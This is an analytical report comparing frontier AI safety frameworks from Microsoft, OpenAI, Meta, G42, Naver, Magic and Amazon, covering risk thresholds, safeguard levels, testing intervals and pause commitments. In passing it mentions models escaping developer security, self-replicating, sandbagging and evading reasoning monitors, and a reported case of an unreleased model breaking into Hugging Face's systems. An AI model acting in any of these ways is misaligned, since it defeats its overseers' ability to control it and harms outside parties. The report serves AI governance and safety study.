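The other difference is in what "pre-mitigation" means. Microsoft's assessment accounts for the effect of "potential system-level mitigations", so a score meant to describe the model without safeguards may already include credit for some. The lowest CBRN grade has a similar problem, because it covers both a model that gives only public information about attacks and one that doesn't respond to such questions at all. This makes sense for a model with working safeguards, but in a pre-mitigation assessment it could give a low grade to a knowledgeable model that has learned to refuse. Microsoft's testers can avoid this mistake by first removing the refusals, using the means provided in the framework's section on elicitation.

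If the pre-mitigation score is low or medium, Microsoft may deploy the model with ordinary safeguards. If it is high or critical, Microsoft adds protections, tests the model again, and can deploy it only if the post-mitigation score is low or medium. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision after receiving a recommendation, which must also argue that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk. OpenAI's 2023 limits did not take benefits into account.

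Microsoft puts this second test under the heading "Post-mitigation capability assessment and safety buffer", but never explains the safety buffer. It may mean the distance between medium, where deployment is allowed, and high, where the serious danger begins. The phrase isn't in the main text of OpenAI's 2023 framework, and its origin is uncertain. Microsoft may also have been thinking of the warning margins that Anthropic and Google DeepMind built into their tests. If so, it moved the idea from the test that detects a danger to the test that checks the safeguards.

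### The thresholds side by side

The upper two grades matter most, because they are the ones that lead to extra safeguards.

| Capability and grade | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN, high | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat | Gives "meaningful uplift" to an expert with a novel threat, or to someone with a general scientific or technical education with a known one |
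| CBRN, critical | Enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or anyone to create a known threat; or makes a threat from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human help | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert with a "highly dangerous novel threat", or "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled person with a known one |
| Cyber, high | Finds high-value flaws in hardened targets by itself and shows how to exploit them, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Gives meaningful uplift to someone of low to medium skill in highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
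| Cyber, critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software by itself, or devises and carries out novel attacks on "hardened targets" from a general goal | Gives meaningful uplift to a low-skilled person in exploiting major flaws, or enables a well-resourced expert to carry out novel strategies against "hardened targets" |
| Autonomy, high | Performs open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks that are a significant step towards self-improvement | Does the equivalent of several days of general human work, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
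| Autonomy, critical | Survives and copies itself in the wild, escapes its developer's security, or does AI research fully autonomously | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the human labour cost |

The CBRN thresholds match most closely. Both companies' scales start with public information and rate help for existing experts with a "known CBRN threat" as medium. They rate novel threats and help for people who know less as high, and "highly dangerous" novel threats as critical. The use of the same phrases at the same levels is much less likely to be a coincidence than the shared order, which two groups of experts might arrive at independently because it is a natural way to rank the danger.

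Microsoft left out much of what made those phrases precise. OpenAI illustrated "highly dangerous" with a new pathogen comparable to the US health authorities' Class A agents, which spread easily and kill many of the people they infect, and reasoned that such a pathogen could cause millions of deaths. Microsoft gives neither the example nor the reason, so its assessors have to decide what counts as "highly dangerous". It also dropped OpenAI's clause about a model that runs the laboratory work itself.

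Microsoft, however, describes the people a model might help in more detail. In its framework, an expert has a PhD-level education, and a medium-skilled person has, for example, an education in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. OpenAI's example of basic training was a single introductory university course in biology. A model can more easily help a science graduate than someone who has taken one course, so in this respect it reaches Microsoft's high grade sooner. But Microsoft requires help with delivering the weapon as well as making it, which delays reaching that grade.

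In cybersecurity, both texts use the phrase "hardened targets" (systems with strong defences) at the critical level, and both refer to novel strategies for attacking them. They differ in who carries out the attack. OpenAI's definition describes a model that can do so by itself when given only a general goal, while Microsoft's describes a model that enables a well-resourced expert to do so. A model that is an excellent assistant to a professional hacker but can't manage a campaign alone could therefore be critical under Microsoft's wording but not under OpenAI's.

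At the lower levels, the two cyber scales measure different things. OpenAI rates a model medium if it makes attackers substantially more productive, for instance by more than halving the time they need for key tasks. Microsoft rates a model medium if it helps beginners with phishing and other simple attacks, and high if it helps people of low to medium skill cause serious disruption. A model that doubled the output of professional criminals using known methods would be medium on OpenAI's scale, but no row of Microsoft's table clearly describes it.

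Microsoft's autonomy thresholds have little in common with OpenAI's. Microsoft grades autonomy mostly by how long a task would take a person: under an hour for low, a few hours for medium, and several days for high. These are the most measurable thresholds in its framework. The critical threshold is close to one of Google DeepMind's from 2024, as both describe fully automating AI research at a fraction of the labour cost. Microsoft therefore appears to have drawn on at least two of the source frameworks. It left out OpenAI's references to models that copy themselves or escape, and did not replace them in 2025.

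### Four grades and two deployment rules

Microsoft's tables list only two different deployment requirements for the four risk levels. Models rated low or medium can be deployed under the company's general Responsible AI programme. Models rated high or critical require "further review and mitigations" and must be brought down to medium or low before release.

OpenAI's deployment rule likewise set its threshold between medium and high. Under its 2023 scheme, OpenAI also could not continue developing a model that remained critical with safeguards in place. Microsoft copied the critical grade but not this restriction. It promises to pause development and deployment over a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, but doesn't tie this promise to any grade.

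Microsoft requires stricter security for a model rated critical than for one rated high. A model rated high needs protection against insiders and most cybercrime groups. Microsoft's examples include encrypting the weights, limiting who has access to them, and hiring outsiders to try to steal them. For a critical model it promises "the highest level of security safeguards", but says that much of the necessary work remains to be done, so an outsider can't tell exactly how strict those safeguards would be. The likely measures include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which would slow the copying of a very large model and give the company more time to notice.

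### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI issued the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025, about two months after Microsoft's framework appeared. In the change log, OpenAI explains that it removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. It kept "high" for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "critical" for those that open a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

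OpenAI's earlier rule against releasing models above medium risk applied only to a model's score with its safeguards in place, and OpenAI dropped this post-mitigation score in 2025. Fortune (2025) made the change sound larger than it was by reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, whereas it had previously refused to release anything above medium.

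OpenAI had come to consider rerunning the capability tests on the protected model a "flawed" approach. The change log does not give the reasons, but the new procedure suggests some. Many safeguards don't affect the model's answers in a test, so repeating the test can't measure how well they work. For example, a company may monitor users and ban those who misuse the model, or give access only to people whose identity it has checked. And even if the model refuses a request in a test, a determined attacker may still find a way around the refusal.

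OpenAI now writes a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur and what would prevent it. The evidence depends on the safeguard. To test its defences against banned users, OpenAI might count how many accounts its own testers can open without detection. To test its response to jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals), it might measure how quickly it fixes a new one. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

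This is better evidence than a second run of the same test, but the standard for passing is vaguer. A post-mitigation score of medium referred to a written description, while "sufficiently" has none, so outsiders depend more on what OpenAI publishes about its reasoning.

Microsoft kept OpenAI's older method. The February 2026 version of its framework, published ten months after OpenAI's revision, still has all four risk levels and requires testing the model again after mitigations are applied. The levels and the retest are connected, because a company that grades a model after mitigation needs a name for a passing grade, which in Microsoft's framework is "medium". OpenAI no longer needed that term once it had abolished the post-mitigation score. Microsoft has not said why it considers the repeated test adequate after OpenAI, which introduced the method, rejected it.

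OpenAI also removed persuasion in 2025. It had adopted five criteria for a tracked category: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with tools that existed before frontier AI, and either immediate or irremediable. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions. It now addresses persuasion through other policies, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning. The argument works well for the lower part of the 2023 scale, where the danger was a large volume of ordinary propaganda. It is less convincing for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their interests, because society might not have time to develop a defence.

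### Tracked capabilities without thresholds

Ten months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Microsoft revised its framework and added a related risk, "harmful manipulation", a model's ability to strategically distort human behaviour or beliefs at scale. The framework now also tracks "loss of control", a model's ability to undermine human oversight so far that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. The revision also adjusted the framework's scope and schedule to new laws.

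Microsoft's new tracked categories have no scale of risk levels, whereas every category in OpenAI's original scheme had one. Under each new category's heading in the appendix on capability thresholds, Microsoft writes only that it is researching how to evaluate models for the risk and how to decide what level of risk to accept. For manipulation, it adds that its terms of service prohibit customers from using its AI services to manipulate people.

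This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. Microsoft says that it gives a model a pre-mitigation score for each tracked capability, using the thresholds in the appendix. It can't do so for loss of control and harmful manipulation, because they have no thresholds. Without a score, Microsoft also has no basis for deciding how much security a model needs, and can't show that safeguards have reduced the risk to medium.

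Microsoft still commits to some work on the capabilities it calls "tracked". For each one, it models scenarios covering who might cause harm, how an AI model would help them, and what technical obstacles they would face. It uses the most important scenarios to guide its red-teaming. Microsoft therefore undertakes to study both risks and to look for signs of them, but it does not say what result would oblige it to act.

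OpenAI's 2025 framework uses the term Research Categories for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. The five categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. Microsoft's two additions would probably belong on that list under OpenAI's definitions, because neither company has settled how to measure them. OpenAI nevertheless attached a possible response to each Research Category, and these responses are more definite than the consequences Microsoft set for its two additions, even though Microsoft classes them as tracked. For example, if testers suspect that a model is sandbagging, OpenAI may assume a cautious upper limit for its real ability.

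OpenAI wrote a separate document, also titled *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and the European Union. It covers cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Like Microsoft's framework, it has no risk tiers for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring a model after release may address influence operations better than testing it beforehand. OpenAI does set out three tiers for loss of control, though it calls most of this exploratory. At tier 2, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including when OpenAI monitors its written reasoning. At tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. Microsoft could have published similar provisional descriptions.

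The same document brings back a bottom grade, now called Tier 1. For CBRN, this tier covers models that offer little more than public information and models that give experts minor help, which the 2023 scheme graded low and medium respectively. Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the high and critical thresholds of 2025. OpenAI now uses two levels for its own decisions and three for regulators.

In September 2026 Microsoft addressed manipulation and human control in a draft code of conduct for the models that Microsoft AI trains, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). The code requires the models to accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and forbids them to help with harmful manipulation at scale. Neither customers nor users can override these rules. The code governs how a model should behave, whereas a capability threshold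 describes what a model could do if it misbehaved, so the code can't supply the thresholds missing from the appendix. Microsoft had not yet trained any current model on the draft and expected the final text to guide development from 2027.

### Grades on released models

Microsoft promised to publish each model's risk classification and the relevant evaluations, except where this would spread dangerous or commercially sensitive information. If it does this for every tracked capability, outsiders can compare its classifications with its thresholds.

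According to the *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card*, Microsoft trained this specialised security model for defensive tasks such as fixing bugs, and not for offensive ones such as deploying malware. Criminals could also use its ability to find vulnerabilities, so Microsoft gives access only to selected customers, after a review. Microsoft's framework lists limited release to trusted users as a safeguard, but this is also a normal precaution for such a product, so readers can't tell from the restriction alone whether the model was classified as high, critical or neither.

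While OpenAI was still assessing Astra, it said it had given the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a cyber rating of high. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the critical level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI released another critical model to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, rated as highly severe.

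Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, a model rated critical before mitigation could still have been released if its post-mitigation score was medium, and OpenAI could have counted customer vetting towards that score. Since April 2025, OpenAI has published a single grade, which describes the model's capability and not the danger that remains after safeguards. Microsoft still has two scores, and a model that is critical before mitigation could be medium after it. If Microsoft announced that a model was "medium", readers would need to know which score it meant before they could compare the model with one of OpenAI's.

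OpenAI's scheme may soon change again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after assessing Astra and after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Meta's three levels

Meta's framework of February 2025 also grades models, as moderate, high or critical, on a scale that resembles OpenAI's with one level fewer. Meta starts from a harmful outcome and grades a model by how far it would bring someone towards that outcome. OpenAI and Microsoft mostly start from an ability, such as helping an expert with a known threat, and infer the danger from it.

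The choice of starting point can change a model's grade. A model might be strong in biology generally but give no help with the particular steps an attacker would need to cause a catastrophe. An assessor who starts from the catastrophe and traces the steps leading to it could grade such a model moderate, while one who grades general assistance might put it higher. Starting from the outcome therefore depends on Meta having thought of the right paths, and a moderate grade offers little reassurance if an attacker finds one it didn't consider.

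Meta had published a fuller framework by July 2026. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI credits Meta's first framework with partly informing the five criteria OpenAI uses to decide which capabilities to track.

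## Numbered safeguard levels and evaluation intervals in the frameworks of G42, Naver and Magic

OpenAI and Microsoft grade how dangerous a model is, while Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) set out how strongly the company must protect a model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also added rules on how often to repeat their tests. Like Anthropic, G42 has numbered levels of safeguards. Naver used the same figures for its testing interval as Google DeepMind, and Magic, like Anthropic, promised to develop stricter rules before its models needed them.

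### One level, two standards

ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard to prevent misuse and a security standard to prevent theft. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy (May 2025), which METR quotes at length, links these standards to capability thresholds. One threshold, CBRN-3, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a CBRN weapon.

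The deployment standard has seven criteria. Anthropic must map how attackers could misuse the model, build several layers of defence, have red-teamers attack them, fix jailbreaks promptly, and decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk is still acceptable. It must also set rules for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards, and document how it meets the criteria when a partner company hosts the model. The red-teaming criterion comes closest to a pass mark, because it requires evidence that attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe.

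Anthropic's security standard requires the company to be highly protected against most attempted attacks by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and states that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard doesn't cover states that devise new methods of attack. Anthropic expects independent experts to check its threat analysis and test its defences periodically.

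The security and deployment standards are separate, so a threshold can require one without the other. For example, Anthropic wrote that advanced cyber abilities might eventually need the ASL-3 security or deployment standard, and that it did not yet know which safeguards would be right.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* has separate scales for security mitigations and deployment mitigations. Google DeepMind wanted security mitigations in place before a model reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), and deployment mitigations in place before releasing the model. Separate scales also let a company match its mitigations to the particular danger. For example, a model that greatly speeds up AI research may need strong protection against theft even if nobody outside the company ever uses it.

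### G42's two scales

G42 announced its framework on 6 February 2025, two days after Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its own. G42 therefore had months to study Google DeepMind's first version and Anthropic's policies of 2023 and October 2024, but almost no time to study version 2.0. Like Google DeepMind's framework, G42's has two scales. The Deployment Mitigation Levels set protections against misuse of a released model, assuming that nobody has broken into G42's systems. The Security Mitigation Levels set protections for the weights and sensitive data. Each scale has four levels, whereas Google DeepMind's first version had five for security.

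The table combines the definitions that METR quotes with the example measures in G42's own summary.

| Level | Deployment | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new safeguards, because the model has minimal hazardous capabilities | No new safeguards; the model may be suitable for open release |
| 2 | Even a determined person can't reliably get CBRN weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks. Measures: live monitoring, prompt filters, detection of unusual behaviour | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Measures: access controls, red-teaming, simulated attacks |
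| 3 | The safeguards resist sophisticated attempts at jailbreaking or other misuse. Measures: red-teaming, phased release, adversarial testing | The safeguards resist concerted, state-backed attempts to steal the weights or key algorithmic secrets. Measures: encryption, access controls that involve several parties, a "zero-trust" network that checks every request |
| 4 | The safeguards resist concerted, state-backed attempts at misuse. Measures: "maximum safety protocols" | The safeguards resist concerted, state-backed attempts to steal the weights. Measures: "maximum security measures" |

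G42's deployment levels form a clear series, from a determined individual to a sophisticated attacker to one with a state's support. The security levels form no such series, because state-sponsored attackers already appear at level 2, and levels 3 and 4 name the same attacker in nearly the same words. If anything, level 3 demands more than level 4, because it also covers algorithmic secrets. Only the measures might separate the top two levels, and G42's summary gives no measures for level 4 that a reader could check.

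G42 defines each level by the attackers it should stop, which is closer to Anthropic's method than the names of G42's scales suggest. But G42's standard is stricter. Anthropic's 2023 standard for ASL-3 accepted that a state might steal the weights at significant expense, while G42's level 2, read literally, requires theft by a state-sponsored group to be highly unlikely at any expense. G42's level also covers more attackers than Anthropic's later ASL-3 standard, which leaves out states that use new methods. It would be surprising if G42 could achieve more at the second of its four levels than Anthropic promised for ASL-3. More likely, G42 listed the attackers without working out what it would take to stop each of them.

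Readers can also draw wrong conclusions when they compare frameworks by level number, because the same number can stand for different degrees of security. Google DeepMind recommended security level 2 for dangers that come mainly from people with few resources, while G42's level 2 is supposed to stop states.

Neither G42's summary nor the definitions that METR reproduces specify a test result that would show that a level's safeguards withstand the attackers they are meant to stop. The list of measures includes red-teaming but not how skilled the testers must be, how long they must try or what would count as failure. Anthropic's criteria are also vague in places, but its 2023 policy at least specified who would test the safeguards and roughly for how long. G42's scales set out what to build, and evidence that the safeguards worked was to come later. The company planned to define capabilities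 and set up basic security in the first six months, then expand red-teaming and monitoring in the next six.

G42 also mixed severe risks with everyday ones. Its capability thresholds cover only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, with autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible additions. But its second deployment level is also meant to prevent jailbreaks that produce misinformation, fraud material and illicit images. A company that serves many industries has good reason to worry about these. However, if one level covers both fraudulent emails and weapon recipes, G42 needs to say whether a single jailbreak of either kind means the safeguards have failed.

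For a company that might publish a model's weights, the most important boundary is between levels 1 and 2. After an open release, G42 can't restrict access, filter prompts or withdraw the model. The higher levels are useful only if G42 recognizes before release that a model is unsuitable for level 1, which makes its first round of tests especially important.

### Fourfold, sixfold and every three months

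In 2023, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Google DeepMind planned to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training.

By version 2.2, Anthropic had relaxed the time limit. It carries out a comprehensive assessment if a preliminary check finds that a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it assessed fully, meaning that the model has had either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic measures the improvements in months because it has no better way to estimate their effect. A model with three times the effective compute and five months of improvements meets neither condition, although the combined change could be large. The Responsible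 Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can still order a full assessment.

Naver's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) came out on 17 June, one month after Google DeepMind's announcement. Naver planned to assess frontier systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold. Naver does not credit Google DeepMind with the sixfold figure, but Google DeepMind is the most likely source because it had published both figures shortly before. The sixfold figure is stronger evidence of borrowing than the three-month interval, which would be weak evidence alone because Anthropic also used it and companies do many things quarterly.

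Naver gives no reason for either figure. It says it uses computing power as an indicator because larger systems usually perform better, but "performance" is not the same as effective compute. A model that answers 30 per cent of questions correctly can't improve sixfold to 180 per cent, so Naver's rule makes sense only if the sixfold increase refers to computing power. Even then, Naver mentions only the computing used in training, not better methods. If a company doubled its computing power and made its training three times as efficient, effective compute would rise sixfold and Google DeepMind's rule would require a test. Naver's rule, read literally, would not require one because computing power would only have doubled.

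Naver also changed how the two figures work together. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, it reaches a *k*-fold increase every 12 × ln *k* / ln *g* months. At tenfold annual growth, a fourfold trigger leads to a test about every seven months and a sixfold trigger about every nine. Because Naver already tests every three months, the sixfold rule would matter under steady growth only if *g* were above 6⁴, or 1,296. In practice, it could only prompt an extra test after a sudden jump, such as the arrival of a much larger model. This reading fits a Naver press release, which described the rule as a trigger for an extra evaluation after a rapid increase.

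Anthropic and Google DeepMind test often so that they notice when a model is approaching a capability threshold, but METR's comparison of twelve frameworks lists no such threshold for Naver. Naver instead sorts AI into three levels of technology. "Hyperscale" systems have no testing cycle, "frontier" systems are tested quarterly, and Naver will decide on "future" systems once their capabilities are clearer. These levels determine how often Naver tests a system but not how well it must protect the system, and Naver's is the only one of the twelve frameworks in which METR found no measures to protect model weights. Naver defines loss of control as the "severe disempowerment of the human species" and wants to know whether this risk grows as systems advance, but it doesn't name a test for it or a result that would be alarming.

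For misuse, Naver uses a separate matrix that classifies systems by whether they have a special purpose and how much they need safety guardrails. Naver's example of a special purpose is biochemical weaponisation. A general-purpose system with little need for guardrails can be released with monitoring, while one with a high need can't be released until the guardrails are in place. A special-purpose system is available only to authorised users, or to nobody if its need for guardrails is high. Sorting systems by purpose and access suits a company with many different products.

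### Naver's change from models to services

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, dated 7 July 2026, drops the three-month evaluation cycle and the sixfold trigger. It also doesn't mention loss of control or biochemical weapons. Naver now classifies risks by whom a service could harm (users, the public or the "AI service ecosystem") and what it could damage (life and physical safety, economic value or fair treatment).

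Naver checks some services more strictly than others. It carries out an impact assessment before launch, and further safety evaluations afterwards, for services that could have a high impact in an area where South Korea's AI Basic Act recognises "high-impact AI". A service with a narrow use and low impact needs safety measures suited to its context, and Naver deals with most problems after launch.

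Naver gives three reasons for the change: it is building AI into its search, shopping and other services; those services increasingly combine several models, including models from other companies; and the AI Basic Act came into effect in January 2026. According to Edaily, a South Korean business news outlet, Naver also moved from a single standard based on performance to one that takes context into account.

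The second reason shows why Google DeepMind's interval was a poor fit. A company can track the computing power it uses for its own models, but it may not know how much a supplier used. The figure would also be little help in assessing a shopping assistant that combines three models and can act for a customer. Naver's newer framework is better suited to such products. But the 2024 framework explicitly listed the danger that one of Naver's own models could give serious help with a weapon, while staff using the 2026 one would have to identify that danger under the general heading of threats to life.

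Google DeepMind also moved away from a fixed multiple. The passages that METR quotes from version 3.0 call for a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, and again if later versions have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. This is more flexible than a sixfold rule, but outsiders can't tell as easily whether a test is overdue.

### Tests for models behind the frontier

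Magic had not deployed a frontier model when it adopted its AGI Readiness Policy. The policy covers four "threat models", or ways in which its systems could lead to severe harm:

- Cyberoffense: for example, the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find new vulnerabilities or break critical infrastructure. Another sign is that a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power would have a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure.
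- AI research: the model dramatically accelerates progress or can replace high-level machine-learning researchers.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation: given its own weights and a prompt to do so, the model could support itself through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make any number of copies.
- Biological weapons assistance, which Magic calls a potential concern: the model enables a non-expert to synthesise a pandemic agent, or an expert to synthesise a new biological threat.

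Magic described these levels as illustrative and promised detailed tests before it deployed frontier coding models. If a model scores above 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before it develops the model substantially further or releases it. If the tests aren't ready, Magic must pause development until they are.

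Magic's approach resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. Both companies put off part of the policy and named the point by which they would have to finish it. But Anthropic had already specified the safeguards for ASL-3, while Magic put off most of its tests and gave only refusals and output monitoring as examples of deployment safeguards. Self-replication was also one of Anthropic's concerns in 2023, and Magic may have taken it from Anthropic.

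The wording on AI research is the closest match between Magic's policy and Anthropic's. Magic refers to "a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling", and Anthropic's version 2.2 has almost the same phrase. That version came out after Magic first published its policy, so either company could have taken the phrase from the other, or both from a third source. Magic did not adopt numbered levels. It also made cyberoffense a full threat model, a sensible change for a company that sells coding models, while Anthropic's version 2.2 still listed cyber operations as a subject for investigation.

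An advantage of Magic's trigger is that anyone with access to the model can check it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft template for smaller developers, gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on LiveCodeBench problems from April to June 2024 as 48.8 per cent, so Magic's 50 per cent was close to what a leading model could do at the time. However, the problems change, and the rule as METR quotes it doesn't specify which period's problems count. Magic also checks the score only when a training run ends, so a single large run could take a model from 30 to 70 per cent before Magic started to write its tests. Anthropic's policy of testing during training was meant to prevent this.

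G42 also starts with preliminary tests, but compares its models with other companies' models instead of using a fixed score. If a G42 model does worse on the relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that is definitely below a capability threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. If the preliminary tests can't rule out a hazardous capability, G42 runs in-depth tests.

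This saves a smaller company from repeating expensive studies, and the inference is reasonable for an ordinary chatbot. But it depends on other developers continuing to produce models that are clearly safe. If more leading models become as hard to judge as Anthropic's were by February 2026, G42 will have to compare its models with older ones or pay for its own in-depth tests.

The comparison also works less well for specialised models. G42 plans to test models made for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, since a test in English could miss what they can do. It also says it needs to develop new measures for biological design tools, which help researchers design molecules and organisms, because there is little earlier work on evaluating them. A general chatbot's score can't show that such a tool is safe. The numbered levels don't solve this problem, because G42 needs a test suited to the model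 before it can choose a level.

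## If-then commitments and the conditions for stopping

G42's safeguard levels and Magic's benchmark trigger protect people only if each company stops something when it falls short. A framework's halting condition determines what stops and when. Most of the later companies adopted the general form of Anthropic's 2023 promise, but they differ over whether a danger they can't control should stop only a model's release or also its development.

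### The form of the promise

An if-then commitment is a company's promise that if a model has a capability *C*, the company will not start or continue an action *A* unless a set of safeguards *S* is in place. The action might be training the model further, using it inside the company or releasing it. In logical notation, the commitment is (*C* ∧ ¬*S*) → ¬*A*. The company can go ahead if it shows either that the model lacks the capability or that the safeguards work.

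The formula doesn't cover cases where tests can't settle whether a model has *C*, as happened to Anthropic with biological weapons by February 2026. In such cases, a company can stop only if it has evidence that the model has *C*, or it can adopt the much stricter rule of stopping unless it has evidence that the model lacks *C*. The formula also doesn't cover a model that is already on sale, so the company needs a further promise to withdraw it.

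METR traces if-then commitments to its own work in 2023, when it proposed that developers write "responsible scaling policies". These would state which capabilities developers could handle with their existing protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improved. Anthropic's 2023 policy was the first, and it applied if-then commitments to both training and release.

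Holden Karnofsky described the general form of these commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. His main example is a model that can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that consumers could not easily get that help, and would delay release or development if it needed more time. Karnofsky argued that such promises reduce risk without slowing work on harmless models, and that voluntary versions could prepare the way for regulation. He treats the delay as part of the commitment, whereas several later frameworks have clear triggers and reasonably clear safeguards but little detail on what happens if the safeguards are not ready.

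### What the later companies promise to stop

The table applies the four questions from the first section to the later companies' clauses. Microsoft's text is the same in its 2025 and 2026 frameworks. Meta's and Naver's clauses come from their first frameworks, and both companies have since published new ones.

| Company | Trigger | What must be in place | What stops until then | Room for judgement |
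|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Tests show that a model has reached a Critical Capability Threshold | "Appropriate" safeguards that pass a second evaluation | Public deployment | Senior leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough |
| Microsoft | Microsoft identifies a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" | Mitigation practices that meet the risk | Development and deployment | "Sufficiently" has no definition for development |
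| Meta, high | The model significantly helps someone towards a catastrophic scenario | Mitigations that bring the risk down to moderate | Release | Meta chooses the scenarios |
| Meta, critical | The model "uniquely" enables such a scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Adequate mitigations | Development | Meta can find another barrier to catastrophe and grade the model again |
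| G42, deployment | G42 can't achieve the necessary Deployment Mitigation Level | That level | Deployment, which G42 must "restrict" | A narrower release may be enough |
| G42, security | G42 can't achieve the necessary Security Mitigation Level | That level | Further capabilities development of that model | Work on other models can continue |
| Naver | Safeguards haven't proved effective | Effective safeguards | Deployment | Naver writes "should", not "will" |
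| Magic, tests | The model passes a benchmark score before Magic's dangerous capability tests are ready | The tests | Development | Magic chooses which version of the benchmark to use |
| Magic, danger | The model passes a "red-line" | Mitigation or containment of the danger | Development, "in the worst case" | Magic decides what counts as the worst case |

Amazon's clause is one of the clearest and one of the narrowest. Amazon can't release a model with a dangerous capability until it has adequate safeguards, for example ones that stop malicious people from reliably getting that capability out of the model. The clause doesn't restrict training or internal use, so if tests showed halfway through a training run that a model had crossed the cyber threshold, Amazon could finish the run and use the model internally while it worked on safeguards.

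This gap is most serious in AI research. A model that can replace human researchers is dangerous mainly because of what it could do inside the company that owns it, and Amazon could use it to develop the next model without releasing it. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, a governance body must approve a safety case before the company releases a model that reaches the AI research thresholds or uses it internally at large scale.

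Microsoft's commitment is broader than Amazon's because it covers development as well as release, but its trigger is much vaguer. For release, a risk is sufficiently mitigated if the model's score after safeguards is low or medium. Microsoft has no such test for development, so an outsider with all the evaluation results couldn't tell whether a pause was due. One advantage of not tying the clause to a score is that it can apply to loss of control and harmful manipulation, for which Microsoft has no thresholds.

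Meta's framework requires the company to stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario only if it can't mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". Suppose a model would be dangerous if Meta published its weights but manageable if Meta kept them and filtered every request. Meta could change its release plan and continue development. That is sensible for misuse by customers, but a thief who stole the weights could use the model without Meta's filters. The word "uniquely" could also exempt a model if a competitor's model was equally dangerous, depending on whether Meta counts other companies' models as alternatives.

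Meta pauses development as soon as a model appears to reach the critical level, then looks for other barriers that would prevent the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds new scenarios to its framework and assesses the model again. Otherwise, development stays paused until Meta has adequate mitigations. The second assessment is reasonable because a scenario can turn out to be less dangerous than Meta thought. But Meta would be revising the test while development of a valuable model was paused, which could give it an incentive to weaken the test. Anthropic took a similar risk in 2023 when it allowed itself to replace a test that had proved too cautious.

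G42 bases its response to a failure on the danger that failure creates. It limits deployment when protection against misuse is weak, and pauses development when protection against theft is weak, because further training would make a stolen model more valuable. The reasoning is similar to that behind Anthropic's separate containment and deployment measures. If G42 applied its levels literally, this would be a demanding promise. Its second security level is supposed to make theft by state-sponsored groups highly unlikely, and G42 would have to stop making the model more capable if it couldn't achieve this.

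Oddly, Magic's commitment is stricter about late tests than about dangerous results. Magic must halt development if it hasn't prepared its tests in time, but if the tests then show a serious danger, a pause is only the last of several possible responses. Nvidia mentioned "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without saying when a pause would be necessary.

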